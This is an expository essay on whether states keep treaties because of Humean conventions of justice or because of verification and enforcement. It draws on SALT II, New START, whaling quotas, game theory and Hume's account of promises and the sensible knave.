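# Whether shared justice or verification binds states to international agreements

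## What it means for a treaty to bind a state

A treaty is a formal agreement between sovereign states, usually a written one. States use treaties to end wars, set tariffs, limit weapons and share fisheries. Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, put the number of treaties then in effect at about 3,000 with many parties and 27,000 between pairs of states. No higher government can force the parties to comply. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have consented, and it has no police force.

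States keep many of these agreements anyway. One tradition, which begins with the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, holds that they do so because every state gains from the practice of keeping treaties. A rival tradition holds that states comply because they fear detection and its consequences. This old dispute in philosophy and international relations now also arises over proposals for agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

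Simmons (1998) reports in *Compliance with International Agreements* that even Hans Morgenthau, a leading twentieth-century theorist of power politics, conceded that states had mostly observed international law "scrupulously" for four centuries. But nobody can calculate a rate of compliance, because that would require counting every occasion on which a state might have broken a rule and did not, and it is far from clear how to do that. Researchers who look at the same conduct therefore disagree, sometimes vehemently, about how much of it the rules govern.

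### Three senses of "bind"

A treaty legally binds a state when international law requires the state to perform it. This rule is called *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), and its standard wording is in Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, which codified the law on treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force "is binding upon the parties to it", and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty, with one narrow exception. A treaty binds only the states that have ratified it (formally confirmed their consent), and no state has to ratify.

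The Vienna Convention is itself a treaty, so Article 26 cannot be what makes treaties binding. A state that doubted whether it had to keep its agreements would have no reason to make an exception for this one. The Convention's preamble describes the rule that treaties must be kept as already "universally recognized", and states had been relying on it long before the Convention entered into force in January 1980. The United States accepts the rule even though it has never ratified the Convention. Lawyers look for the rule's source in custom and in general principles of law, but this leaves open why custom itself binds.

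A treaty binds a state morally when breaking it would be wrong. Legal and moral duties usually go together, but a state can have one without the other. If a dictator signs a treaty pledging the country's river water to a neighbour for a century, then falls from power a year later, the next government inherits the treaty because it legally binds the state, not the ruler. The law of treaties does not settle whether that government would wrong the neighbour by breaking it.

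In the motivational sense, a treaty binds a state when it changes what the state does. This causal claim is hard to establish because it compares the state's conduct with what the state would have done without the treaty. States write treaties to serve purposes they already have, as Simmons points out, so it is difficult to tell how much of their later conduct is due to the treaty and how much to those purposes. The states that ratify are also not a random sample.

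A treaty can bind a state in one of these senses but not in another. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which would have capped their long-range nuclear forces. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, President Carter asked the Senate to set the treaty aside, and it never entered into force. Both governments then pledged to keep its terms anyway, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, and both did so until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). In May 1986 President Reagan announced that American decisions would be based on the Soviet threat and not on "a flawed SALT II Treaty".

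So for about six years neither side had a legal duty to perform the treaty. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has at most a weaker duty not to defeat its purpose. Yet the text seems to have influenced what both sides did, though how much is debatable. American forces were already below the limits, so the treaty required little restraint from Washington at the start. Anyone who thinks that a public pledge creates a moral duty will say that the two governments owed each other something, whether or not the treaty was ratified.

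### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Compliance is conduct that matches what a treaty requires, whatever the reason for it. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* illustrates this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. At the end of 2012, one could tell whether a state that had accepted a cut in emissions had made the cut without knowing whether the treaty had anything to do with it.

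Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, collects cases where states complied with a treaty for reasons that had very little to do with the treaty. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, and compliance was nearly perfect. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and pollution had fallen along with output. A state can therefore comply fully with a treaty that does not bind it in the motivational sense. Raustiala also argues that a high rate of compliance may be a sign that a treaty is doing little, and that a treaty states often break may still have changed their behavior considerably. The number of treaties states keep is therefore weak evidence for any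 theory of why they keep them.

Kingsbury (1998), in *The Concept of Compliance as a Function of Competing Conceptions*, disputes the common assumption that everybody shares this simple notion of compliance, and argues that what counts as complying depends on what one takes law to be. The objection has force for vague duties. If a treaty promises foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", somebody must decide what those words rule out before anybody can say whether a state has complied. The objection is much weaker for a numerical limit on missiles, and most of the agreements that matter to the dispute between Hume's heirs and their rivals contain limits of that kind.

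Verification is gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies. Under SALT II, each side would have relied on "national technical means", chiefly its own photo-reconnaissance satellites. New START, which from 2011 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, added notifications and inspections. The two sides sent each other more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons over the treaty's lifetime and inspected each other's missile, bomber and submarine bases, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026).

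Enforcement means making a party worse off for breaking an agreement. A third party may do this, as when a court awards damages. Between states, the injured party more often does it itself, by withdrawing whatever it was giving in return.

The last years of New START show why these terms should not be confused. In January 2023 the US government reported to Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance because Russia was refusing to let inspectors in (the Arms Control Association quotes the finding). The United States had detected a breach and announced it publicly, but no authority could fine Russia or order it to open its bases. Almost its only remedy under the treaty was to respond in kind by withholding its own data. On 21 February Russia suspended its participation in the treaty.

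Russia also said that it would keep respecting the caps, and it appears to have mostly done so, although no American inspector had visited its bases to count warheads since 2020 and the notifications had stopped. The U.S. State Department (2025) complained that without the notifications it had lost a principal means of tracking what Russia was dismantling and converting, and it again declined to certify compliance. Yet in the same report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, the department expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. Russia may at times have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number. It therefore broke the treaty's verification rules but kept, or very nearly kept, its limits on weapons. Russia was not entirely unwatched, since the American finding must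 rest on some evidence.

Verification can also mislead. Raustiala notes that the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale-catch data and may have far exceeded its quotas, so part of that nearly perfect record rested on false reports.

### Two states and a weapon

Whether a state will comply with a treaty when it could get away with a breach depends on what it wants. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard situations that help explain this.

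In both games, two states, A and B, agree not to build a certain weapon, and each then either refrains or secretly builds it. A would rather have both refrain than have both build, and its worst outcome is to refrain while B builds. The games differ in how A ranks being the only state with the weapon.

If A and B would each most like to build the weapon while the other refrains, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If B refrains, A does better by building. If B builds, A again does better by building, since otherwise it faces the weapon without one of its own. B reasons in the same way, so both build and end up with an outcome they like less than the one they had agreed on. Information does not help, because A would build even with perfect proof that B was complying.

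If each state likes joint restraint best, perhaps because the weapon is expensive, dangerous to its owner, or worth having only to counter the other side's, they are in an assurance game. A refrains if it expects B to refrain and builds if it expects B to build, so the agreement can hold or collapse as expectations change, even if preferences stay the same. Proof that B is complying gives A enough reason to refrain, but so might a long record of good conduct, B's evident lack of interest in the weapon, or a promise that A has grounds to believe. How confident A must be depends on how much it stands to lose if it is wrong, which a ranking of outcomes does not show.

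Outside observers often find it hard to tell which game two governments are playing. In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired, and the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. Russia's Foreign Ministry said the parties were "no longer bound by any obligations", in a statement quoted in The Independent's *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*. A week later the foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did, according to TASS's *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies*.

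A player in an assurance game would talk this way. Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists similarly warned in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that each side might load hundreds more warheads "out of fear that the other is doing so". But a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to make the same announcement if it hoped that the other side would hold back.

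Real cases also involve more than two states, and restraint by one rival may not be enough to reassure a state that has several. Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026) reported that on 5 December 2026 Lavrov doubted that returning to the earlier arms agreements would be much use, and pointed to French plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe and to the British and French arsenals. Washington wants China to join the talks.

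Both games described here last one round, but states deal with each other for decades, which changes the prisoner's dilemma considerably. If B will respond to a breach by building too, A has to weigh a period of advantage against the loss of B's restraint in all the years after. Political scientists call an agreement "self-enforcing", in Simmons's sense, when each party keeps to it because continuing is worth more than ending it. Such an agreement can work without a court, but B must find out about a breach, and A must value the future benefits it would lose. Breakout, a breach that gives a lasting advantage before the others can respond, removes the second condition even when everyone can see the breach.

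### The two answers

A convention, in Hume's sense, is a regular way of acting that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it and gains when all do. On the conventionalist account, obligations of justice, including the duty to keep treaties, arise from such conventions. The account predicts that states will keep many agreements that nobody polices, because each state has an interest in maintaining the practice and because people come to disapprove of breaking it. It does not require states to be generous, and it allows that they sometimes cheat.

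The enforcement view is that a treaty constrains a state only as far as breach is likely to be detected and penalized. Its proponents can accept that states keep most of their treaties and explain this, as Morgenthau did, by interests that happened to coincide or by the power of the other party. The whaling quotas are the kind of case they have in mind. They expect a signature alone to have little effect when a treaty forbids something a government badly wants.

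Both the enforcement view and the conventionalist view appeal to reputation. A state that breaks its word may find fewer partners afterwards, and the enforcement view can count this loss as a kind of enforcement. But Simmons observes that breaking a treaty does special damage to a state's reputation only where people already agree that legal agreements create a more serious obligation than other kinds. That damage therefore depends on the practice the conventionalist describes. And if every loss of trust counts as enforcement, it is hard to imagine a treaty kept for any other reason, and the enforcement view no longer rules anything out. The view is more informative if it counts only the responses that other parties deliberately make to a breach they have detected.

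The view is often shortened to the claim that states keep agreements "only through verification", which combines a claim about information with a claim about sanctions. The first is that a state will not comply unless it has evidence that the others are complying. The second is that a state will not comply unless it would be penalized for a breach. In an assurance game, the first claim may be true and the second false, since inspectors can reassure both sides without any threat of sanctions. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, evidence has no effect on compliance unless it can lead to a penalty, and the inspectors' role is to make sure the right party is penalized.

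Evidence can also lead to a penalty indirectly. Simmons describes a theory of Xinyuan Dai's in which monitoring bodies with no powers of their own inform voters at home, who then punish the government for its breach. For these reasons, a finding that states comply better with inspected treaties than with uninspected ones would not decide between the two answers. The conventionalist does not object to inspection, which may create the expectation of compliance that a convention needs to work.

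## Hume's account of justice as a convention

Hume published his theory of justice in 1740, in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, and returned to it in 1751 in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He used "justice" in a narrower sense than fairness, mainly to mean keeping three rules. People keep what they possess (stability of possession), goods change hands only when the owner agrees (transfer by consent), and people do what they have promised (performance of promises). In *Of the source of allegiance*, Hume argues that no society can survive without these rules, but that a small one can survive without a government. States have no government above them, and a treaty is a promise, so his argument bears on whether treaties can bind states without a government to enforce them.

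### Scarce goods and limited generosity

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume starts with what people can take from each other. Nobody can take another person's peace of mind. An attacker can ruin someone's health or strength but gets no use from them. Possessions, however, are as useful to a thief as to their owner, and there are never enough to satisfy everyone.

Human generosity is too limited to solve the problem. Hume thought other philosophers had exaggerated human selfishness, and pointed out that most heads of families spend the larger part of their fortunes on their wives and children. But someone devoted to his family has a strong motive to take from strangers. If goods were abundant or generosity unlimited, the rules of justice would be pointless. Nobody claims to own air because there is plenty of it, and Hume thought that affectionate married couples stop caring which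 of them owns what.

Hume thinks no other passion is strong enough to hold back the desire for gain, so that desire has to restrain itself. With a moment's thought, people see that they will end up with more if society holds together than if everyone grabs what they can. This argument doesn't depend on whether people are good or wicked, only on whether they are sensible enough to see where their interest lies.

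### Agreement without a promise

Seeing this does not yet produce a rule, because a person who leaves other people's goods alone while they take his is worse off. Hume's solution is for each person's conduct to depend on the other's. One man notices that he would benefit from respecting his neighbour's possessions if the neighbour respected his, and the neighbour notices the same. Once each has shown this to the other and both know it, they act accordingly, which Hume calls a convention.

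Hume's example is two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. Each pulls his oar because he expects the other to pull, and neither would get anywhere alone. Hume thought languages and money developed in the same way. Rules of property developed slowly, as people learned from the trouble that breaches caused, and each lesson made them more confident that everyone else had learned it too.

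Hume says little about how the practice gets started. He thinks that once people have let each other know they will respect property if others do, whoever has the first opportunity will act justly and the rest will follow. This seems optimistic, since the person who goes first takes the greatest risk. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, Sugden (2019) suggests a more gradual account on Hume's behalf, in which small groups of self-interested people come to respect one another's possessions and the practice spreads from there.

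A single just act may do more harm than good. If a decent man returns a fortune to a miser or a bigot, the public loses. The benefit comes from the whole system of such acts. In *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume compares benevolence to a wall, which rises a little with every stone, and justice to a vault, in which each stone would fall without the support of the others.

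Cruise, in *Hume's Account of the Scope of Justice*, concludes that Humean obligations of justice are reciprocal. A person has to follow the rules of a convention if and only if the other participants do too. The duty to pull a drowning child out of a pond is different, since it does not depend on whether anyone else rescues children. The law of treaties has a similar reciprocal rule, which allows one party to a two-party treaty to suspend or end it if the other commits a serious breach. On Hume's account, doing so is consistent with justice, because one party's compliance serves no purpose without the other's.

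### Why a promise needs a convention behind it

Hume calls it absurd to explain the rules of justice by saying that people promised each other to follow them. The theory must also explain why people keep promises, and a further promise to keep them could not explain this, because people would need a reason to keep that promise too. The Vienna Convention's declaration that treaties are binding has the same problem, since the Convention is itself a treaty.

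In *Of the obligation of promises*, Hume argues that no act of the mind expressed by the words "I promise" could by itself create a duty. The act cannot be a resolution, because a person can resolve to do something and then change his mind without wronging anybody. It cannot be a desire, because people promise things they dread. It cannot be willing the promised action, because that action lies in the future and the will governs only what one does now. Finally, the promiser cannot will the obligation into existence, because for Hume an obligation depends on how people feel about an action and its omission, and nobody can change those feelings by deciding to. He compares the supposed power of the words to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ.

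The words get their force from a practice, and Hume explains the need for it with two farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that a day's help leaves the helper 1 worse off and the man he helps 3 better off. If each helped the other, both would come out 2 ahead. But the neighbour would have to help first. Once the first farmer has his corn in, he has nothing to gain from his neighbour and would lose 1 by helping him. The neighbour foresees this and does not help, so both lose their harvests.

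Each farmer in this story understands the other perfectly and would see if the other refused to help, so an inspector would be no use to them. They need something that would make it worth the first farmer's while to return the favour.

A promise provides it, because by using a set form of words the speaker accepts what Hume calls "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. The first farmer must then weigh a day's labour against all the help he might want in later years, from this neighbour and from anyone else who hears of the breach. This works only if people already treat the words in this way, news of a breach spreads, and future help is worth having. Hume therefore calls interest "the first obligation" to keep a promise.

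Hume is closer to the enforcement view than his reputation as its opponent suggests, because in his account people keep their agreements largely for fear of losing others' trust. That loss is a penalty, but nobody has to organise it or sacrifice anything to impose it. People simply stop relying on someone who has let others down, as they would anyway to protect themselves.

Hume treats promising as a tool, so its rules depend on what makes it useful. A man who makes a promise while secretly intending to break it is still bound, because promises would be useless if private reservations cancelled them, but a man who is obviously joking is not bound. Fear can lead someone to promise payment to a surgeon for treating a dangerous wound or to a robber, yet only the promise to the surgeon binds. Hume thinks that only public convenience can explain the difference. If he is right, a government that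 signs a treaty in bad faith is as bound by it as one that intends to comply.

### From interest to moral obligation

So far the account has given people a reason to keep the rules, their own interest, but no duty to do so. Hume calls this interest the natural obligation to justice and holds that it must come before any moral obligation. *Hume on the Artificial Virtues* (Sayre-McCord, 2014) explains that this is because Hume judges actions by their motives. If the only motive for keeping a promise were that keeping it is virtuous, the explanation would be circular, because one would still need to know what made it virtuous. Some other motive has to come first, but Hume finds no natural one that always favours justice, since self-interest, kindness and concern for the public each sometimes favour an unjust act.

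The moral obligation develops as society grows. In a small group everyone can see that a breach causes disorder. In a nation, people easily lose sight of this when they stand to gain from a breach, but they still notice other people's breaches. Even if the injustice happens far away and costs them nothing, they share the victim's distress through sympathy, and so they disapprove. They then extend the rule to their own conduct, partly because they also sympathise with what others think of them. Parents and politicians strengthen these feelings, but Hume denies that politicians could have invented them, because words like "honourable" would mean nothing to people who had no moral feelings to begin with.

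Hume says in a footnote that interest comes first in time, but not "in dignity or force". Sayre-McCord observes that people don't admire someone as true to his word if he keeps a promise only because it happens to benefit him. Yet Hume also concedes that sympathy with the public interest is too weak to control people's passions. It makes them condemn a breach by somebody else, but often doesn't stop them from committing one.

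### Government, and what happens without it

Hume, in *Of the origin of government*, asks why people break rules that plainly serve their interests. He answers that people value things according to how near they are as well as how good they are. A person planning what to do in a year's time chooses the greater good, but when the day arrives, a smaller good within reach attracts him more. Injustice usually brings an immediate benefit, while the damage it does to society comes later. Everyone has this weakness, and each person's breach gives the others a further reason to cheat, because a man who alone kept the rules would be the "cully", or dupe, of his own integrity.

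Hume thinks people cannot cure themselves of preferring immediate gains to the more remote benefits of justice, but they can give a few of them an immediate interest in justice. These are magistrates, who are content with their station and have no stake in most of their subjects' quarrels, so they gain little from injustice and a lot from order. They punish breaches and settle disputes, which the parties judge badly because each favours his own side. Government therefore supplies both enforcement and an impartial judge of who has complied.

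Hume argues that government can also get people to cooperate when there are too many of them to manage it on their own. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each knows the project will fail if he does not do his part. A thousand people cannot do this because each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the rest.

Hume thinks people can live without government and not be at war with one another. In *Of the source of allegiance* he cites the native peoples of America, who he says live in peace and have rulers only in wartime, though he had no first-hand knowledge of them. Where people own little, they have little to gain from robbing each other. But in large, rich societies, he adds, promises that no government enforces would have "but little efficacy".

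States do not fit either description. There are fewer than two hundred of them, and many of their most important agreements have only two parties, so they are more like the neighbours with the meadow than the thousand. Both sides of a two-party arms treaty know that it ends if either abandons it. But states own a great deal worth fighting over, and immediate gains, such as winning the next election, tempt their leaders. States also lack Hume's remedy. A magistrate can judge between two farmers because he does not care which of them wins, but governments are themselves parties to the quarrels between states. On this reasoning, treaties should last best when they have few parties and one party's failure quickly ruins the benefit for all, and worst when many parties share a burden and nobody would miss one contribution. Hume himself went on to argue that justice binds states less strongly than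 persons.

### Coordination or dilemma

In 1969 the American philosopher David Lewis gave Hume's idea an exact form in a book called *Convention*. According to *Convention for One Thought* (2026), Lewis's account is arguably still the received view in philosophy. His definition, which Smit quotes, concerns some regularity R in how the members of a group act in a situation that keeps coming up. R is a convention if the following are true, and everyone in the group knows that they are and knows that the others know it:

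1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform to R.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If no more than one person is departing from R, everyone would rather that person conformed too.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with R, that everyone would prefer in the same way if all or all but one were following it.

Driving on the left in Britain meets all five conditions. The fifth requires a convention to be arbitrary, and this one is, because driving on the right would have worked as well. The fourth applies to a member's own conduct as well as to other people's, so each member must prefer to conform to R when all the others do. This rules out a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer to be the only one who departs from R.

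A ban on a weapon fits this definition awkwardly even in an assurance game, where both states like joint restraint best. The obvious alternative to "nobody builds it" is "everybody builds it", but a state that had built the weapon would hardly want its rival to build one too. Hume's notion is looser. Sugden reconstructs it with four conditions: everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone prefers to conform if the others do, and everyone prefers general conformity to having no rule at all. Restraint by both sides would meet all four conditions in an assurance game but would fail the third in a dilemma played once.

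Philosophers disagree about which game Hume had in mind. Russell Hardin argued in a 2007 book on Hume that social order in a large society rests on conventions of coordination. Barry replied in *David Hume as a Social Theorist* (*Utilitas*, 2010) that, despite some appearances, Hume's main argument is about prisoner's dilemmas. On Barry's reading, justice is a cooperative convention that solves a dilemma, and once a society grows beyond some small size, only a state can solve it. Barry traces this argument to Thomas Hobbes, who held that people need a sovereign to escape constant war.

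Lewis, Hardin and Barry disagree even about Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. Lewis accepted it as a convention because the men have to match their strokes. Hardin answered that once they have decided to row, they have no alternative to keeping time, so there is nothing for a convention to settle. Barry thinks both added a requirement that Hume never made, since for Hume it is enough that the two agree to row. *Hume on Conventions* (2023), a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, uses the boat to distinguish Hume from Hobbes. As the notes present it, each person in Hobbes's state of nature does better by striking first whatever the other does, whereas each man in the boat does better by rowing as long as the other rows.

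Hume's text partly supports each side. The appendix to the *Enquiry* describes schemes that lose "all advantage, if only one perform", which fits the example of the rowers. But the first farmer gains by taking his neighbour's help and giving none back, and each of the thousand landowners gains if the rest drain the meadow without him. Those two cases are dilemmas, so the examples favour Barry's reading overall.

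Still, a convention that lasts has to become more like Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where each has a reason to row as long as the other does. The farmers face a dilemma until promising exists. Once a man who breaks a promise loses his neighbours' trust, he may prefer to keep his promises, provided that the others keep theirs. The disagreement is then about whether loss of trust is a strong enough penalty. Barry can reply that it is too weak in a large society, and that Hume brought in magistrates for exactly that reason.

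A treaty that solves a coordination problem sustains itself once everyone knows its terms. Under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, for example, two powered ships meeting head-on each turn right. No captain gains by secretly turning left, so captains have reason to follow the rule even without inspectors. But if the parties to an arms treaty face a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that both would gain from restraint does not give either a reason to hold back. Anyone who applies Hume's account to such a treaty has to find something that changes the payoffs, such as the value of future dealings or some substitute for a magistrate.

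### Modern versions of the farmers

In *The Informal Game Theory in Hume's Account of Convention*, Vanderschraaf (1998) argues that Hume went further than Hobbes and Locke, who had also given examples of problems that resemble games. Hume added general conditions under which people resolve such problems and described several ways they might come to do so. Vanderschraaf builds on this in *Strategic Justice* (2018), where he argues that justice is convention. On this view, the requirements of justice are the mutually advantageous arrangements of one's society, and people have reason to obey them because obedience serves their own ends, given that they expect others to obey.

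Sugden, who works in the same tradition, had already adapted the farmers' example into what he calls the Mutual Aid Game. He modelled it on British workers who, before the welfare state, took up collections for sick workmates. In each round, one randomly chosen worker falls sick, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. A contribution costs the giver much less than it benefits the sick worker. Everyone starts in good standing. The rule is to contribute if, and only if, the sick worker is in good standing. A worker who fails to contribute when he should loses his good standing and regains it by contributing the next time the rule requires it.

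Following this rule is in each worker's interest as long as the others follow it and the game is likely enough to continue. With two workers, and the cost of 1 and benefit of 3 from the farmers' example, a chance of another round above one half is enough. No state is involved, but everyone has to know who has paid.

The game also shows that such a scheme might leave some people out. Sugden reports Vanderschraaf's "Vulnerability Objection" that, if justice is mutual advantage, we seem to owe nothing to people who cannot contribute. Hume invited this objection in the *Enquiry* when he imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment, and concluded that we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of America this way, and had thrown off all restraint in dealing with them.

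Vanderschraaf replies by adding to the game workers who fall sick like everyone else but can never contribute, and whom the rule always treats as in good standing. If there are not too many of them, the rule is still a convention that the others gain by keeping. Sugden accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. He argues that two self-interested people would never make such a bargain if one of them had nothing to give, so the arrangement is not mutually advantageous, and people who adopt it do so out of humanity. He also thinks Vanderschraaf mistakes Hume's aim, which was to explain why people feel bound by certain rules, not to say what justice really is. Sugden's reading is closer to Hume's text, but it offers little reassurance to a weak state that has nothing to offer its neighbours and no way to hurt them.

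### The sensible knave

Everyone in the Mutual Aid Game can see who has contributed. Near the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume considers a "sensible knave" who takes advantage of the occasions when nobody can see what he does. The knave agrees that society needs rules of property and promising, and he usually keeps them. But occasionally he can make a large profit by breaking one without noticeably damaging the system, and then he breaks it.

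Hume admits that it would be "a little difficult" to find an answer that satisfies the knave. If the knave's heart does not rebel at the idea of dishonesty, he has lost a considerable motive to be honest. Hume mostly describes people unlike him, who loathe treachery too much to be swayed by profit and who value a clear conscience. Hume adds that even a knave who is never caught has given up his own good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This may well be true of honest people, but it gives the knave no reason to change unless he already cares about what he is giving up.

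Hume has one argument that appeals to the knave's own interests. He says knaves mean to cheat in moderation and in secret, but are tempted into going too far and lose everyone's trust for good. This is a sensible warning, but it shows only that knavery is risky. Sugden suspects that Hume had changed his mind. In the *Treatise* he claimed that breaches are against a person's long-term interest even in a large society, but in the *Enquiry* he does not contradict the knave who denies it. Barry adds that the knave already has to allow for the chance of punishment, because he lives in a country with courts and police. Without them, cheating would look even more attractive to him.

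The Soviet Union behaved like the sensible knave when it stayed in the whaling treaty and falsified its catch reports. A state has no conscience, and its officials, who do, may feel no shame about deceiving a rival on their country's behalf. Hume's appeal to inward peace therefore has little force against a cheating government, which leaves his warning that cheats overreach and get caught. A government has more reason to worry about that when the other parties are watching closely.

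## Hume's argument that justice binds states less strongly

Hume argues in *Of the laws of nations*, a five-paragraph chapter of the *Treatise*, that rulers have the same duties of justice as their subjects but may break them for lesser reasons. He repeats the argument more briefly, and with a clearer test, in the *Enquiry* section *Of Political Society*. J. L. Mackie and Marshall Cohen both returned to these passages in the twentieth century.

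Hume says that societies with governments find some new rules useful once they live side by side. They protect each other's ambassadors, declare war before they start fighting, and do not use poisoned weapons. Private persons do not need these rules, which he calls the laws of nations. But the three older rules of justice still apply between states, for the same reasons as between individuals. States that did not respect one another's possessions would always be at war. If they took goods without consent they could not trade, and if they broke their promises they could not form alliances. A state's duty to keep a treaty is therefore the ordinary duty to keep a promise.

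### Same extent, less force

Hume starts from the maxim that morality is freer for princes than for private persons, which few politicians will admit to but rulers have always acted on. He takes it to mean that princes have all the same duties as private persons, including the duty to keep promises, but are bound by them less strongly. The morality of princes has "the same extent" as that of private persons but not "the same force", and a prince may break its rules "from a more trivial motive".

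Private promises vary in how strongly they bind, too. If someone promises to meet a friend for lunch and to repay a loan from that friend, both promises are real, but a bad cold excuses him only from the lunch.

Hume thinks nobody could seriously hold that treaties have no force among princes. Princes make treaties, so they must expect to gain from having them carried out, and the prospect of further gains gives each prince a reason to do his part. In the *Enquiry*, Hume argues from experience that treaties have some influence, because states make them every day and these would be "so much waste of parchment" if they had none.

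The fact that states keep signing treaties is decent evidence that treaties influence some rulers some of the time. A ruler may sign a treaty hoping that only the other side will keep it, but this works only if the other side expects both to keep it, and states would stop expecting that if nobody ever kept treaties. Continued signing is poor evidence of how much treaties influence rulers, because states also sign treaties that merely record what they already meant to do, as they did with the whaling quotas.

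In Hume's view, breaking a treaty is still generally wrong. A prince can be excused by a "more trivial" motive than a private person would need, but Hume says that even people of very corrupt morals do not approve of a prince who breaks a treaty simply because he chooses to. He says that all princes claim to respect the rights of other princes, and that some of them mean it. The rest would have little reason to pretend if nobody cared whether they respected those rights.

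Hume is less clear about whether a prince with a good enough motive does anything wrong. He writes that the prince may "lawfully" break the rule, which sounds like permission. A paragraph later he writes that people must give "a greater indulgence" to a prince who deceives another than to a gentleman who breaks his word, and people show indulgence to someone who has done wrong. The difference matters to the injured state because a prince who had permission owes it nothing, while one who only had an excuse may still owe it compensation or at least an apology.

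### The steps of the argument

Hume's reasoning runs as follows:

1. The natural obligation to justice is the interest that the parties have in the practice of keeping its rules.
2. The moral obligation arises from this interest and is stronger or weaker as the interest is.
3. States need one another less than individuals do.
4. So the moral obligation to keep the rules is weaker between states than between individuals.

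Hume also implicitly assumes that parties who need each other less have a smaller interest in the rules that make their dealings possible. This seems safe enough, but the other steps in his argument need more examination.

Hume compares what would happen to individuals and to states if they stopped observing justice altogether. Individuals could not live, because society would collapse, whereas states would lose a good deal but carry on. This comparison concerns the practice as a whole, and someone can have an interest in the practice of keeping promises without having an interest in keeping a particular promise. The sensible knave, for example, wants promising to survive but still profits from breaking his word today.

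Individuals may need the practice of justice more than states do, but no single breach ends that practice. One more private fraud among millions of people does less damage than one more broken treaty among fewer than two hundred states. Similarly, people need water more than diamonds, yet losing a glass of water is a smaller loss than losing a diamond. If we judge a duty by the harm that a single breach does, the ruler's duty might well be stricter than the private person's.

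Hume can reply, as with the fortune returned to the miser, that the kind of act matters, not the single case. This reply is consistent, but it leaves open what kind of act a treaty is. Hume classes it with dealings between states, which are useful but not indispensable. Someone else might class a peace treaty with promises on which many lives depend, and conclude that it binds more strictly than almost any private promise.

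The step from interest to moral obligation is also less secure than Hume makes it look. A duty that arises from an interest may not shrink when the interest does, since habits of approval can outlive their causes. Hume himself says of the duty to obey a government that moral obligation need not cease when the interest behind it ceases, because people are "mightily addicted to general rules" and carry them further than the original reasons warrant. The *Enquiry* has an example from the sexual morality of his time. Hume thought that chastity was a duty because parents have to stay together to raise children, yet people expected it just as much of women past childbearing age.

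People who have learned from childhood that promises must be kept might therefore condemn a king's breach as harshly as a private person's, whatever states need from each other. In the chapter on obedience, Hume answers that people make an exception to a general rule when the exception is common enough to look like a rule itself. He was thinking of tyrants, of whom there are many examples in history. Broken treaties are probably common enough too. But if so, people are lenient partly because they have seen so many treaties broken, and treaties could be broken that often no matter how badly states needed them.

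### An alliance that has become costly

According to the *Enquiry*, "reasons of state" can release a ruler from a treaty in an emergency if keeping it strictly would harm either party "in a considerable degree", while a private person may break a promise only in "the most extreme necessity". Hume attributes the rule for rulers to all politicians and most philosophers, and he does not dissent from it. The rule is stricter than the one in the *Treatise*, which allowed rulers to break treaties from a "more trivial motive" than private persons would need, without setting a minimum.

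Suppose that state A has promised to defend state B, and a powerful neighbour attacks B. If A honoured the alliance, it would lose several thousand soldiers and a tenth of its national income for two years, but its survival would not be in danger. Suppose also that a woman has guaranteed a friend's loan, the friend cannot pay, and she will have to put a tenth of her income towards the debt for two years.

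By Hume's standard the woman has to pay, because her loss, though painful, is nowhere near extreme necessity. A may stay out of the war, because its loss is surely considerable. If the alliance required only a small shipment of supplies, A would have to send it, and both A and the woman could refuse if keeping their promises would ruin them. The two standards give different answers only when the loss is heavy but bearable.

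An alliance exists to secure help that involves such losses, since B did not need a treaty to get help that A could give without loss. If a considerable loss releases A, B's guarantee lapses when an enemy attacks in strength, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to fear attacking. If states applied Hume's standard freely, their alliances would be much less useful, and Hume thinks the duty to keep treaties comes from their usefulness.

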